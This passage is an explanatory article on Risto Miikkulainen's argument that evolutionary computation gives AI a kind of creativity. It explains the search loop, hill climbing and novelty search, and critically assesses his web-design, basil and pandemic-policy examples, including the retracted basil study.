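# Risto Miikkulainen on creative AI through evolutionary computation

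## Evolutionary search and what Miikkulainen means by creativity

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods loosely modeled on biological evolution. A program keeps many candidate solutions to a problem at once, varies them, selects the better ones and repeats. Risto Miikkulainen, a Finnish-American computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has argued for more than a decade that such methods can give artificial intelligence a kind of creativity, because they can find good solutions that no person knows yet. His argument depends on how the search works and on a definition of creativity that is less demanding than the everyday one.

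Miikkulainen came to evolutionary computation from research on the brain. For his doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, which he finished in 1990, he built neural network models of language processing and memory. He told Beyer (2015), in *Evolutionary computation*, an interview for the publisher O'Reilly, that he had continued that work since. He is better known for neuroevolution, in which a program evolves neural networks instead of training them on examples. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), he worked at Sentient Technologies, an AI company, from 2015 to 2018, and has since been at the information technology company Cognizant, where he is now vice president of AI research. Some of his main examples come from this commercial work, so he has a business interest in the method as well as a scholarly one.

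### Ten years of the same argument

In the O'Reilly interview of 26 October 2015, Miikkulainen already contrasted predicting what will happen with making things that did not exist before. He wrote a VentureBeat article titled "Machines are becoming more creative than humans" in April 2016, and a post titled "Evolution is the New Deep Learning" for BEACON, a research center on evolution, in March 2018. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, has more than fifty authors, including Miikkulainen. The journal Artificial Life published it in 2020.

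The central text is Miikkulainen's short paper *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2019). He gave keynotes on the theme that year in Leipzig, Helsinki and Wellington. A longer version, *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation: Principles and Examples* (2020), adds three applications and appeared in *SN Computer Science* in 2021. He discussed the same ideas for two hours on episode #177 of the Lex Fridman Podcast on 19 April 2021, and lectured on them at New York University in April 2024.

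Miikkulainen's latest statements accompany a textbook, *Neuroevolution: Harnessing Creativity in AI Agent Design*, which he wrote with Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang and David Ha for MIT Press. He announced the free online edition on 19 November 2025 in Cognizant's *Introducing Neuroevolution* (2025), with print to follow in 2026. The case appears in nearly the same words in three sets of slides: Miikkulainen, Risi and colleagues' *Neuroevolution*, from an October 2025 keynote; Miikkulainen's *Introduction* (2026), from a February 2026 course; and Miikkulainen, Risi and colleagues' *Evolution of Neural Networks* (2026), from a July 2026 conference tutorial.

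Miikkulainen's ambition has shifted a little since 2019, when he called creative AI through evolution the likely "next deep learning". A good part of the 2026 tutorial is about using evolution to help deep learning, reinforcement learning and large language models, though its closing slides still mention a possible path to artificial general intelligence.

### One generation, step by step

One application in the 2020 paper is Ascend, a product that redesigns web pages so that more visitors sign up or buy something. One such page is enough to illustrate the whole procedure.

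A human expert first lists the page elements that may change, the values each may take and any combinations that are not allowed. Suppose the list has four heading texts, three heading sizes, six colors, five background images and six orders for the content. A page is then a row of five numbers, such as (2, 1, 5, 3, 4), and there are 4 × 3 × 6 × 5 × 6 = 2,160 possible pages. The row is the encoding, which Miikkulainen also calls the genotype, a term from biology. The program decodes it by building the actual page, the phenotype, with heading text 2 in size 1 and so on.

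The program then scores the candidates with a fitness function, an automatic measure it uses to select among them. Here the measure is the share of visitors who do what the company wants. That share is usually between 1 and 4 percent, so Miikkulainen figures that estimating it takes about 2,000 visitors. Even then the estimate is rough. At a true rate of 2 percent, 2,000 visitors yield about 40 sign-ups, give or take 6, so the program cannot reliably distinguish a 2.0 percent page from a 2.3 percent one and will sometimes keep the wrong candidate. The method tolerates these errors because a good heading or color tends to appear in several candidates at once and is tested on new visitors in every generation.

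Selection discards the low scorers and keeps the others as parents. Crossover makes new candidates from parts of two parents. Cutting (2, 1, 5, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 5, 1, 2) after the second number and swapping the tails gives the offspring (2, 1, 5, 1, 2) and (4, 3, 5, 3, 4). Both parents had color 5, so both offspring have it, and crossover between these two cannot introduce another color. Mutation can introduce one through a random change, such as turning (2, 1, 5, 1, 2) into (2, 1, 6, 1, 2). The new candidates join the population, the set of candidates the program holds at one time, and the next generation starts with decoding and scoring.

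With a few dozen candidates, Ascend usually finds a page that beats the original within 10 to 20 generations. Testing thirty candidates over fifteen generations covers at most 450 different pages and takes about 900,000 visitors, while testing all 2,160 pages would take more than four million. Real projects can have far larger lists, which make a full test infeasible.

Neuroevolution applies the same loop to neural networks. The row of numbers might hold a network's connection strengths. Decoding the row builds the network, which is then scored on how well it steers a robot or plays a game.

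Miikkulainen does not think evolutionary computation copies biology closely. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called crossover the workhorse of biological evolution and said that computer scientists rely more on mutation, which they increasingly guide with statistics. He said they are also impatient and discard weak candidates at once. He suggested that larger populations, weaker selection and more time might produce a different kind of creativity. Biological evolution also has no written goal. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments that likewise have none, in which digital organisms compete for processor time or storage space and those that copy themselves persist. This is the usual sense of open-ended evolution. In another set of course slides, *Open-ended Neuroevolution* (2026), Miikkulainen lists open-endedness as something that could make neuroevolution more powerful. The three applications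 in his 2020 paper all have explicit goals.

He contrasts this loop with hill climbing, which improves one solution by small steps and keeps only the changes that help. A designer might change the color of the page, keep the new color if sign-ups rise or restore the old one if they don't, and then try the heading size. In the 2019 paper, Miikkulainen describes human engineering design as hill climbing from an existing design. He puts deep learning in the same class because training adjusts a network a little at a time along a gradient, a direction of improvement computed from known examples. He also includes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, because it explores small changes around one current solution. He argues that creative problems are too large, have too many variables and are too misleading for small improvements to one solution to lead to the right one.

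Web page designs are easy to test on real visitors, but crops take a long time to grow, and testing a strange candidate on patients or as a public health measure may do harm. For such cases, Miikkulainen replaces the real trial with a surrogate, a learned model that predicts how a candidate would perform. Miikkulainen and colleagues describe two steps. First, they train a model on past records to predict outcomes from situations and actions. Then the program searches for a strategy that picks an action in each situation, using the model to score candidates. In a project on growing basil, the team grew a few hundred recipes and used the model to score about a million. Because the search optimizes predicted performance, it depends on the model's accuracy. A learned model is usually most reliable for candidates similar to those already tried, and the most original candidates are very different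 from those. The basil team therefore grew the best recipes at the end to check the predictions.

### Modeling tasks and creative tasks

Training a surrogate is an example of what Miikkulainen calls modeling, and the search that uses it is an example of what he calls creativity. In a modeling task, as he describes it in the 2019 paper, the data include the right answer for each case, such as the label "dog" for a photograph or the English translation of a Chinese sentence. A network learns from these pairs and then handles new cases of the same kind. He wrote at the time that AI "works great in tasks where we already know what needs to be done." In a creative task, nobody has the right answer, or even a good one, so someone or something must discover it. His examples include web pages, engineering designs that perform well at low cost, and recipes for growing plants in controlled greenhouses.

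A creative task in Miikkulainen's sense has no known right answer, but it needs a way to score attempts. A designer who doesn't know which page is best can still count the sign-ups each one gets. Miikkulainen illustrated this to Beyer with a chess player who loses and knows that some moves were poor, but not which ones. The feedback covers the whole game and doesn't identify the right moves, and evolution is one way to search under those conditions. His account excludes work for which nobody can agree on a score, unless people act as judges. Much of what people ordinarily call creative has no agreed score.

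The line between the two kinds of task is less firm than the 2019 paper suggests. In it, Miikkulainen counts game playing among the successes of modeling and writes that massive labeled data exist for each of them, yet one of the works he cites is about reinforcement learning, which does not need such labels. Two years later, on the podcast, game playing was his first example of a task where the right answer is unknown. Both descriptions can be true, because a program can learn chess by copying the moves of grandmasters, which is modeling, or by trying moves and seeing who wins, which is discovery. He also used the stock market as an example of both kinds of task. He gave Beyer stock market prediction as a case of a known task, and in 2021 he gave investing as a case where nobody will ever know the optimal decisions. The distinction therefore applies better to ways of posing a problem than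 to problems themselves. His later phrase for it, "from prediction to prescription", fits this reading well.

Generative AI makes the distinction even harder to maintain. Language and image models learn from existing text and pictures, which is modeling by the 2019 criterion. In the Cognizant post of November 2025, Miikkulainen still wrote that these models stay within the boundaries of their training. Three months later, in the course slides, he listed generated images, prose and molecules as examples of AI moving beyond imitation to new solutions, and kept a separate heading for "decision AI", which works by search. He has since worked on creativity with language models. In *Caesar*, Liang, Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2026) present an agent that explores the web, maps what it finds and then refines its answers by looking for novel perspectives. They report a 13 to 23 percent improvement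 over leading research agents on creative synthesis tasks. Neither of the two components they describe is an evolutionary search. One can still argue that evolution is well suited to creative tasks, but by Miikkulainen's own recent usage it is not the only creative technique.

### New, useful and surprising

On the podcast, Fridman asked Miikkulainen how an algorithm could be creative. Miikkulainen defined creativity as requiring novelty, usefulness and surprise, and said that evolutionary computation certainly meets all three conditions. Lehman and colleagues use what they call the standard definition, under which creativity requires inventing something original and effective. Surprise is also important in their paper, but they define it separately, as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, and they stress that it is part of the experimenter's subjective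 experience. Miikkulainen is a co-author of that paper, but this is weak evidence that he prefers its definition, because the organizers made everyone who had submitted a selected anecdote a co-author.

Without the third condition, a program that saves some fuel by tuning a valve to a setting nobody has used before would count as creative, though few people would call it that. Miikkulainen made the same distinction in 2015, when he told Beyer that the cases that excited his group were those in which evolution goes beyond optimizing something familiar and produces novel and surprising solutions.

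But surprise depends on who is watching and when. Designers who worked with Ascend saw loud, garish pages so often that they gave the program a rude nickname. The next garish page may be a new combination and may work very well, but it won't surprise anyone who knows the program. By the three-part test, it is less creative than the first one, although the same procedure made both. A newcomer who has never seen such a page would have to disagree, so the test is easiest to pass when the observer knows the least.

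One solution is to measure surprise against what experts expected before the result came in. Patent law similarly asks whether an invention was new, useful and not obvious to a skilled person at the filing date. Miikkulainen seems to have this in mind, since he points out that the basil result surprised the biologists on the team as well as the programmers. By this standard, a discovery that was creative when it was made remains creative after people get used to it. The remaining difficulty is showing what experts expected, because people overestimate afterwards how predictable an event was. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this hindsight bias and to trust experimenters' reports of their own surprise. A record made before the result is better evidence than these reports. In the basil project, the team had capped the daily hours of light before the search began, which shows what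 they took to be reasonable.

A result can also be surprising without being entirely new. One of the four groups of anecdotes in the 2018 paper is about digital organisms that arrived at solutions already present in nature. These solutions were new to the program, and they astonished the people who ran the experiments.

Whether a solution is "useful" or "effective" also depends on its purpose. The program evaluates candidates only by the fitness function, so a candidate can earn a high score through a flaw in the goal or the simulator and still be useless to the person who wrote the function.

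Neither definition requires intention or understanding. Lehman and colleagues grant that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity, but they think it parochial not to call evolution creative when its products would be called creative if a human had made them. When Miikkulainen described a simulated robot that "faked" a move to mislead its rival, he added that he was using anthropomorphized terms. Earlier in the same conversation, he agreed that human creativity has a lot to do with knowing that one's time is limited and wanting to make it count. Nothing in the loop of encoding, scoring and selection corresponds to that. When he calls an evolved web page creative, he is describing the page and how it compares with what people knew and expected, and the claim would stand even if the program had no insight into web design.

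## Why he thinks creative problems need a population

In both versions of the paper, Miikkulainen argues for evolution because of the search spaces of creative problems, meaning the sets of all possible solutions. He argues that these spaces are too large to explore fully, even with many restarts. They also have many dimensions, so a search must find good values for many variables at once. Finally, they are deceptive, because steps that raise the score can lead away from the best solution. He argues that hill climbing does badly in such spaces, and he counts human design, deep learning and reinforcement learning as forms of hill climbing.

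Miikkulainen thinks a population does better than separate searches because its members share what they find. A hundred separate searches would be at most a hundred times as fast as one, but crossover lets one search reuse a good part of a solution that another has found. A population also stores combinations of values that work well together, without anyone having to model them. A thousand variables form about half a million pairs and 166 million triples, too many to model one by one. When the main score is misleading, a population can also pursue several objectives or novelty.

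### Ten small traps

A standard test problem shows how this is supposed to work. A block of four bits scores 4 if all are ones, and otherwise 3 minus the number of ones. Steepest-ascent hill climbing repeatedly tries every single-bit change and keeps the best one, stopping when none raises the score.

| Ones in the block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
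| Number of such blocks | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Where the climber ends | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 1111 | 1111 |

From 0110, removing a one raises the score and adding a one lowers it, so the climber goes to 0000 and stays there. It reaches 1111 from only 5 of the 16 starting points. *Fitness Inheritance in the Bayesian Optimization Algorithm* (Pelikan and Sastry, 2004) used a string of ten such blocks. The climber solves all ten with probability (5/16)^10, so it needs about 112,590 random starts on average. At roughly 540 evaluations per climb, that is about 61 million evaluations.

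The failed climbs still contain useful material. A climb solves about three of the ten blocks on average, and twenty climbs together have a better than 99 percent chance of solving every block at least once. If one candidate has the first five blocks right and another has the last five, cutting both in the middle and joining the good halves solves the whole problem.

However, crossover has to keep the blocks intact. Uniform crossover takes each bit at random from either parent, so crossing 1111 with 0000 preserves the four ones only once in sixteen tries on average. Pelikan and Sastry write that most crossover operators need exponentially many evaluations on this problem, which is as bad as blind search. Their own algorithm uses the better candidates to learn which bits belong together.

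Sharing partial solutions works when the program is given, or can learn, what the parts are. Qiao and Gallagher (2024), in *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm*, studied a form of recombination that uses known block boundaries. They proved that for m blocks of k bits it needs, with high probability, at most on the order of m³2^k evaluations. Their upper bound for a single candidate that changes only by mutation is on the order of (mk)^k ln m. For ten four-bit blocks, these expressions give 16,000 and about 5.9 million, leaving out constant factors, though the ratio of two upper bounds is not a measured speedup. But in an experiment with six blocks, a genetic algorithm with uniform crossover found the solution only about half the time, even with ten times the budget and all the solved blocks in its population.

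### A multiplexer, a foundry and a sorting network

Miikkulainen offers one example for each difficulty. To illustrate size, he uses the multiplexer, a circuit whose address bits choose which data bit to output. Six address bits can choose among 64 data bits, so the circuit has 70 inputs, and there are 2^(2^70) possible functions of those inputs. He writes that light would take 95 years to travel the length of this number printed in 10-point type. The number has about 3.55 × 10^20 digits, so his figure is right if the type fits ten digits to the inch.

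Miikkulainen and colleagues credit the result to Babak Hodjat and Hormoz Shahrzad in 2016. Shahrzad and Hodjat's (2015) *Tackling the Boolean Multiplexer Function Using a Highly Distributed Genetic Programming System* had used the 11-input version to compare full scoring on one machine with partial scoring spread over many. The problem is easier than the size of its search space suggests, because a circuit that handles a few addresses correctly is already a visible part of the answer. Miikkulainen also says that multiplexers are easy to design by algorithm. By his own definition the task is not creative, because people know the right answer. He reports no hill climber's result for comparison.

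Miikkulainen's example of high dimensionality is a metal-casting schedule that Deb and Myburgh optimized in 2017. Such a schedule can have a billion variables, each the number of objects of one type to cast in one melt. Deb and Myburgh found near-optimal schedules partly by using human knowledge of the problem's structure, which they built into the starting population and variation operators. In 2019, Miikkulainen wrote that most other methods were limited to "six orders of magnitude" fewer variables, which he changed to "several" in 2020. Neither figure applies to gradient descent on neural networks, which was used to train the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. High dimensionality is a much greater obstacle when there is no gradient to follow, as when the variables are whole numbers of castings.

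The sorting network is the most relevant of the three because it produced a new result. Such a network sorts a list through a fixed series of comparators, each of which compares two items and swaps them if they are out of order. The aim is to use as few comparators, and as few layers of simultaneous comparisons, as possible. The problem is deceptive because making a network smaller often requires rebuilding much of it. Shahrzad, Hodjat and others combined several objectives to define a useful region of the search space, then rewarded novelty within it. Miikkulainen reports that this method found a new minimal network for 20 inputs, and that it was faster and gave better results than traditional evolution, multiobjective evolution or novelty search alone. These alternatives are all evolutionary, so the comparison provides little evidence about hill climbing.

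### The Royal Road result

*When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, 1994) reports a direct comparison in which the genetic algorithm, an evolutionary method that typically relies on crossover between strings, did badly. John Holland had proposed that these algorithms work by finding short, good building blocks and joining them into larger ones. The team designed a problem that should have been ideal for this, called a Royal Road. A 64-bit string is divided into eight blocks of eight bits, and each block scores 8 points if it is all ones and nothing otherwise.

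The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average. A simple hill climber that flipped one random bit at a time, and kept the change unless the score fell, needed 6,179. Two other hill climbers never solved the problem within 256,000 evaluations. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that these two failed because they accepted only improvements. Most changes to an incomplete block leave the score the same, and the successful climber could keep accepting such changes until it completed a block.

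The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of hitchhiking. The first candidate to complete a block has many wrong bits elsewhere, but its high score lets its copies take over the population, and the wrong bits spread with them. Crossover between near-copies produces little that is new, so the population, though still large, no longer carries out many different searches.

Mitchell and colleagues also calculated how fast an ideal version could be. It would draw a fresh random string each time and copy any newly completed block into a saved string, needing only about 700 evaluations in total. It can't be used in practice because it has to know the blocks in advance. The hill climber needs about 301 evaluations to complete one block, and it wastes more and more changes on finished blocks as it goes, so its expected total is 301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or 6,549.

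A real genetic algorithm can get closer to this ideal with a large population and slower selection. The team tried a 128-bit version with sixteen blocks, in which the score rose only slightly when a candidate completed a block, a pair of blocks or a group of four. Both methods took about as long to complete a first block. The genetic algorithm completed pairs and groups of four much faster, and reached groups of four about twice as often. Neither method completed a group of eight within a million evaluations, and the team called the results preliminary.

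Later mathematicians gave a stronger reply. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), a survey, describes a problem for which Jansen and Wegener proved that a simple genetic algorithm with crossover takes polynomial time, while evolution with standard mutation alone almost certainly takes exponential time. In a 30-bit version, the score leads the search to strings with twenty ones in a row. Mutation then has to turn all ten remaining zeros into ones, whereas crossover can combine a string that has its ones on the left with another that has them on the right. *Many Objective Problems Where Crossover is Provably Essential* (2024) extends this work to problems with many objectives.

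Mathematicians built these problems to favor crossover, and the gain can be much smaller elsewhere. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) proves that on the simple task of maximizing the number of ones in a string, crossover makes evolution at least twice as fast as mutation alone, apart from minor terms.

The Royal Road result shows that a population does not always beat hill climbing on problems with building blocks. It does not refute what Miikkulainen says about deception, because the Royal Road problem has long flat stretches but no slopes that lead the wrong way. On the four-bit blocks above, the successful hill climber would get stuck at 0000 like the others. Miikkulainen cites Forrest and Mitchell's 1993 report of this work in support of building blocks, without mentioning that the hill climber won.

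### Rewarding difference

In the four-bit block, 0111 has the lowest possible score but is one change away from the best solution. A search that selects by score throws it out. Novelty search avoids this by ignoring the score and rewarding candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Someone then checks at the end whether any of them solved the problem.

Miikkulainen's main example is a simulated two-legged robot from work by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, which he describes in the textbook's chapter on open-endedness. An evolved neural network senses whether each foot is on the ground and controls six motors, two at each hip and one at each knee. The robot's behavior is summarized by its position after 15 seconds, and it counts as novel if earlier robots ended up elsewhere.

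Suppose the program rewarded distance instead. The first robots all fall over, and the one that throws itself forward lands farthest. Lunging farther raises the score but doesn't lead to walking. A robot that swings one leg and topples backward scores badly, even though the leg swing could be part of a good gait. Novelty search keeps that robot if it lands somewhere new. Once robots have fallen in all the nearby places, the only new places are farther away, and a robot has to take steps to reach them.

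On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Miikkulainen said the robots failed in all sorts of ways before the search found a very efficient walk. He said this happened because a candidate can keep being different only by using how its world works. He also said the search produced a lot of garbage, and someone outside it had to pick out the gems.

The experimenter still guides novelty search a good deal by choosing what counts as different. Final position is closely related to walking. If the program had compared joint angles instead, it could have kept finding new ways to fall over. The sorting network results also suggest that novelty works better combined with objectives than alone.

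### What open-ended evolution still lacks

Even novelty search usually runs on one task with one kind of robot. In *A Biological Perspective on Evolutionary Computation* (2021), Miikkulainen and Stephanie Forrest, who had worked on the Royal Road, compared evolution in computers with evolution in nature. They concluded that the computer version falls short in three main ways: it uses small populations with strong selection, usually encodes solutions too directly, and has never produced a major transition.

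In a major transition, units that used to reproduce on their own join into a larger unit, take on different roles and lose the ability to reproduce separately. Single cells did this when they formed multicellular organisms, and selection then acted on the organism as a whole. Miikkulainen and Forrest suggest that simulated agents might make a comparable jump by inventing roads and vehicles, which later generations could build on. The closest example they describe is a project in which virtual creatures evolved to run, turn and hit. Researchers packaged these skills as modules, from which the creatures evolved pursuit and attack, and later a choice between fighting and fleeing, but people designed each jump to a higher level. Biologists can describe the natural transitions but don't know in detail how they came about, so programmers have no detailed process to copy.

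The other shortcomings are easier to address. Under weak selection, a slightly harmful mutation can survive long enough to become useful in combination with another. In most evolutionary programs, such mutations survive only as what Miikkulainen and Forrest call "accidental hitchhikers". Miikkulainen also said on the podcast that an animal can succeed by being stronger, faster, larger or smarter, or by eating something else, while a program usually has one goal. He thought that having many ways to succeed encourages exploration and leads to more creative solutions.

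In 2022, Meyerson, Qiu and Miikkulainen made some progress with expressive encodings, in which small genetic changes can have very large effects. The textbook gives an example with two parent programs that both output all zeros. They differ in the values of two variables, and a quarter of their offspring output all ones. The four-bit block requires this jump, which ordinary crossover can't make because crossing 0000 with 0000 can only give 0000. The chapter also discusses a 2015 experiment by Lehman and Miikkulainen on mass extinction. Candidates spread over a grid of 401 by 401 cells, and every 2,500 generations or so all but five died. Refilling the grid favored lineages that change quickly, and the survivors' descendants ended up about 50 percent more adaptable than candidates that had never gone through an extinction.

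Others have worked on weaker selection. In *Evolutionary Computation: A Paradigm of Natural Generative AI and Creative Synthesis* (2025), Gupta, Shi and colleagues propose evolving one population on several tasks at once. A variation that is useless for one task may help with another, so it has a better chance of surviving.

None of this has produced a major transition, as the textbook acknowledges. The hope is that computers, which the textbook describes as a million times more powerful than a couple of decades ago, will make huge populations and very long runs possible. Language is one of the transitions on Miikkulainen and Forrest's list. In *Neuroevolution insights into biological neural computation*, a 2025 review in Science, Miikkulainen proposes its evolution as a grand challenge. Simulated animals have evolved simple signals, but he says structured language is much harder.

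### The "next deep learning"

In 2019, Miikkulainen predicted that evolutionary computation was about to take off, as deep learning had when computers became fast enough for methods that already existed. He expected evolution to benefit more from extra computing power than hill climbing would, because a population can explore many parts of the search space at once.

That has not happened. Deep learning kept growing, and by 2026 language models trained by gradient descent had solved famous open problems in mathematics. These are creative tasks by Miikkulainen's definition, since nobody knew the answers and a proof checker can tell whether an attempt succeeds. The mistake was to infer what a trained network can discover from how it learns. Training is hill climbing, but when the trained model looks for a proof, it searches among arguments instead of weights, and it can jump to an approach very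 different from its last one.

Some of these successes may also have involved population search. A laboratory might have its model write thousands of attempts, keep the best and build on them, which would be close to an evolutionary loop, or it might let the model work through a single line of thought. If the laboratory doesn't disclose its method, the result isn't evidence for or against the need for a population.

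In other cases the evolutionary part is public. Gupta, Shi and colleagues point to FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that use language models in an evolutionary search for better programs. The model writes variations on earlier programs, an automatic test scores them, and the better ones are used to produce the next round. These systems support Miikkulainen's view that selection and stored partial solutions are useful for discovery. They also depend on a gradient-trained model to propose changes much more sensible than random mutations, so evolution here complements deep learning rather than replacing it.

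Miikkulainen's group has used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models, and he and his colleagues list language model optimization among the ways neuroevolution can boost machine learning. In the usual form of evolution strategies, a program makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scores them, and moves the original toward the changes that did best. Each step uses a population, but the search still improves a single solution. In 2019, Miikkulainen cited OpenAI's paper on evolution strategies when he classed reinforcement learning as hill climbing. By that classification, his group's fine-tuning is also hill climbing, and it starts from a model already trained by gradient descent.

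## Evolved solutions that surprised their designers

Miikkulainen supports his claim that evolution is creative mainly with examples. His 2020 paper describes applications in web design, agriculture and public health, and in interviews he adds stories about simulated robots and game players. The strength of each example as evidence depends on what people measured and whether anyone checked the result outside the evolutionary search.

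### A garish sign-up box

Miikkulainen illustrates Ascend with two versions of a sign-up box. The human-designed version is elegant and restrained. The evolved one has neon colors, strong contrast and bold text, and its conversion rate, the share of visitors who did what the site's owner wanted, was 45 percent higher. The details appear to be in *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation*, a 2017 case study by Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues. According to the company's page *How Ascend Finds Effective, Surprising Webpage Designs*, the "ugly widgets" came from a search over 381,024 possible designs, the same number as in the case study.

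The box belonged to a site that directs people to online courses. Designers had already tuned the box by hand with a standard testing tool, and it converted 5.61 percent of visitors. They picked nine elements to vary, with two to nine values each. The program started with 37 candidates, each made by changing one element of the existing page. In 60 days it went through four generations and tested 111 designs in 599,008 user interactions. The best design converted 8.22 percent, an estimated gain of 46.6 percent. The top designs had bright backgrounds that set them apart from the site's blue banner, a white button with black text, and wording such as "Get Started" instead of "Request Info".

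An estimate of this kind tends to be too high. Testing a page on 2,000 visitors leaves a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points at a true rate of 2 percent. If thirty pages all have that true rate, the luckiest will show about 2.6 percent on average, an apparent gain of roughly 30 percent. This error grows as a program tests more candidates.

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2018), in *Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, write that the apparent winner is most likely a candidate that "got lucky with evaluations." They add a final round of testing. The program saves the top candidates from every generation and, when evolution ends, shows only these to new visitors. It drops the worst performer, divides the next batch of visitors among the rest, and repeats this until one is left. The program reserves about 10 percent of each generation's visitors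 for this round. In tests with simulated traffic, the round made the choice of winner more reliable without requiring extra visitors. *A Comparison of the Taguchi Method and Evolutionary Optimization in Multivariate Testing* (2018) describes another safeguard. Ascend picks the candidate with the highest probability of beating the existing page instead of the one with the highest measured rate. The calculation starts from the average of all the pages tested, so a short lucky streak counts for less.

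For the course site, the team ran a separate A/B test that showed visitors either the original or one of the three best designs. In about 6,500 interactions, the winner beat the original by 43.5 percent, close to the first estimate, and the other two beat it by 37.1 and 28.2 percent. If visitors were split equally among the four designs, the 95 percent range for the winner's true gain is wide, from roughly 10 to 85 percent. But the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, which makes this the best supported of the three applications.

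The case study has other limits. Its ten authors all worked for the company that sold Ascend. They compared the evolved designs only with the existing page, not with designs another search method could have found using the same 600,000 interactions. They counted a click on the search button as success, so the result doesn't show whether more people found a course that suited them.

### Basil that doesn't need to sleep

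Miikkulainen's first example of a creative algorithm on the Lex Fridman Podcast was a search for the best way to grow basil. By his account, his team and the MIT Media Lab were looking for the best growing conditions in a computer-controlled container. They required at least six hours of darkness a day, because nature has nights. The search soon pushed every recipe to that limit, so they removed the requirement, and the best recipe then kept the lights on around the clock. He said the basil "will be bigger, it will be tastier."

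The paper on the experiment, *Flavor-cyber-agriculture* by Johnson, Meyerson and colleagues, supports much less than this, and the journal PLOS ONE retracted it in October 2021. It describes three rounds of nine trays, with three trays in each round reserved for a standard control recipe. That leaves 18 trays for new recipes, while Miikkulainen spoke of 200 or 300 recipes on the podcast and of "a few hundred" in his 2020 paper.

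The paper also describes the search differently from Miikkulainen. A recipe had three variables: hours of light, hours of ultraviolet and brightness. In the first round, people chose 18 hours of light. In the second, a geometric rule spread the recipes over the available range, and some had 21 hours. A surrogate model chose recipes only in the third round. To build it, the team evolved formulas that predict flavor from the three variables, scoring two million of them. They kept six and calculated each one's prediction at every point of a 100 × 100 × 100 grid. The grid points are the "about a million" recipes in Miikkulainen's account. Evolution therefore produced the model, but an exhaustive search picked the recipes. The search didn't need a population because there were only three variables.

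The paper gives the permitted range as 0 to 24 hours and doesn't describe recipes clustering at an 18-hour limit. The simplest useful formula was always a constant multiplied by the hours of light. Under such a formula, predicted flavor is highest at the longest permitted light period, so the recommendation could only be 24 hours. The growers were right to test that prediction, but extending a straight line to the end of its range takes little creativity.

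"Flavor" meant the amounts of 17 aroma chemicals compared with the control trays. Many recipes with 22.5 to 24 hours of light roughly doubled these amounts. The paper reports no tasting, so "tastier" is an inference from chemistry. The team found that plants with more aroma chemicals tended to weigh less, which contradicts "bigger". The control trays received 18 hours of light and no ultraviolet, while the best new recipes had longer light and ultraviolet. Johnson and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the hours of light, but 18 trays is a small sample for separating the two factors.

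Constant light was not a new idea either. The team's paper cites a 1976 study in which Skrubis and Markakis grew basil under 24-hour light, although team member John de la Parra told MIT News in 2019, "You couldn't have discovered this any other way." Johnson and colleagues write that they didn't know of the study when they ran the experiment. Its plants under constant light weighed about 25 percent more than those given nine hours, which lends some support to "bigger", though not in comparison with 18 hours. The study did not measure total aroma chemicals, so that part of the finding could still have been new.

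The finding is doubtful. According to the journal's *Retraction* (2021), the team grew one tray per recipe and pooled four plants from it before the chemical analysis. In the first and third rounds, they measured each pooled sample only once. Nobody can therefore separate the effect of a recipe from the effect of a tray's position or a faulty measurement. The journal's experts also thought the data too limited for the team's type of model, and an editor found that the data did not adequately support the conclusions. Miikkulainen and four of his co-authors disagreed with the retraction and stand by the findings, while de la Parra did not respond or could not be reached. Miikkulainen's 2020 paper and the podcast came before the retraction. A proper test would involve growing several trays of each recipe, with the same ultraviolet light for all of them, and having people taste the leaves without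 knowing which recipe they came from.

### Policies for a pandemic

In spring 2020, Miikkulainen's group at Cognizant applied evolution to COVID-19 restrictions such as closing schools and workplaces. The group used the two-step surrogate method to search for strategies instead of single designs.

The group first trained a neural network, the Predictor, on records of cases and restrictions in many countries. The Predictor forecasts the number of cases from a country's history and its planned restrictions for the coming weeks. The program then evolved a population of other networks, the Prescriptors, which recommend how strict each type of restriction should be. It scored each Prescriptor on the number of cases the Predictor forecast under its recommendations and on their overall strictness, which stood in for economic cost.

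These two aims conflict, so there is no single best Prescriptor. Suppose one leads to 10,000 forecast cases at a strictness of 40, a second to 15,000 at 25, and a third to 16,000 at 30. The third is discarded because it is worse than the second on both counts. The first two are kept because each is better than the other on one count. The Prescriptors that remain form a Pareto front, and a government can choose among them based on how many cases it would accept for a given amount of freedom.

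Miikkulainen reports that the system identified schools and workplaces early on as the most important places to restrict. For the United States in May 2020, after the first peak, it suggested alternately opening and closing workplaces. He calls this solution creative and acknowledges that it "may sound unwieldy," but he cites a recent modeling study in which human researchers also raised the possibility.

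He also writes that the strategies could have been more effective than the measures governments actually took. Any such comparison needs a model of what would have happened in the spring of 2020. If the Predictor is that model, evolution favors strategies that benefit from its errors, and the same errors then make those strategies look better than they are in the comparison. Errors were likely. Governments often closed schools, workplaces and other places in the same week, which makes the effects of each closure hard to separate. Few countries had reopened and closed again by May 2020, so the records contained little about alternation. Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020) call the experiments in *From Prediction to Prescription* early and "still limited by available data."

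One of the reported discoveries is partly an interpretation. After a lockdown, the system recommended more restrictions that authorities can enforce, such as limits on events and international travel. Miikkulainen says it had detected that people were becoming less willing to comply. He may be right, but other explanations are possible, because the Predictor learned from case numbers and official restrictions, which contain no direct information about compliance.

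### Discoveries, exploits and a broken robot arm

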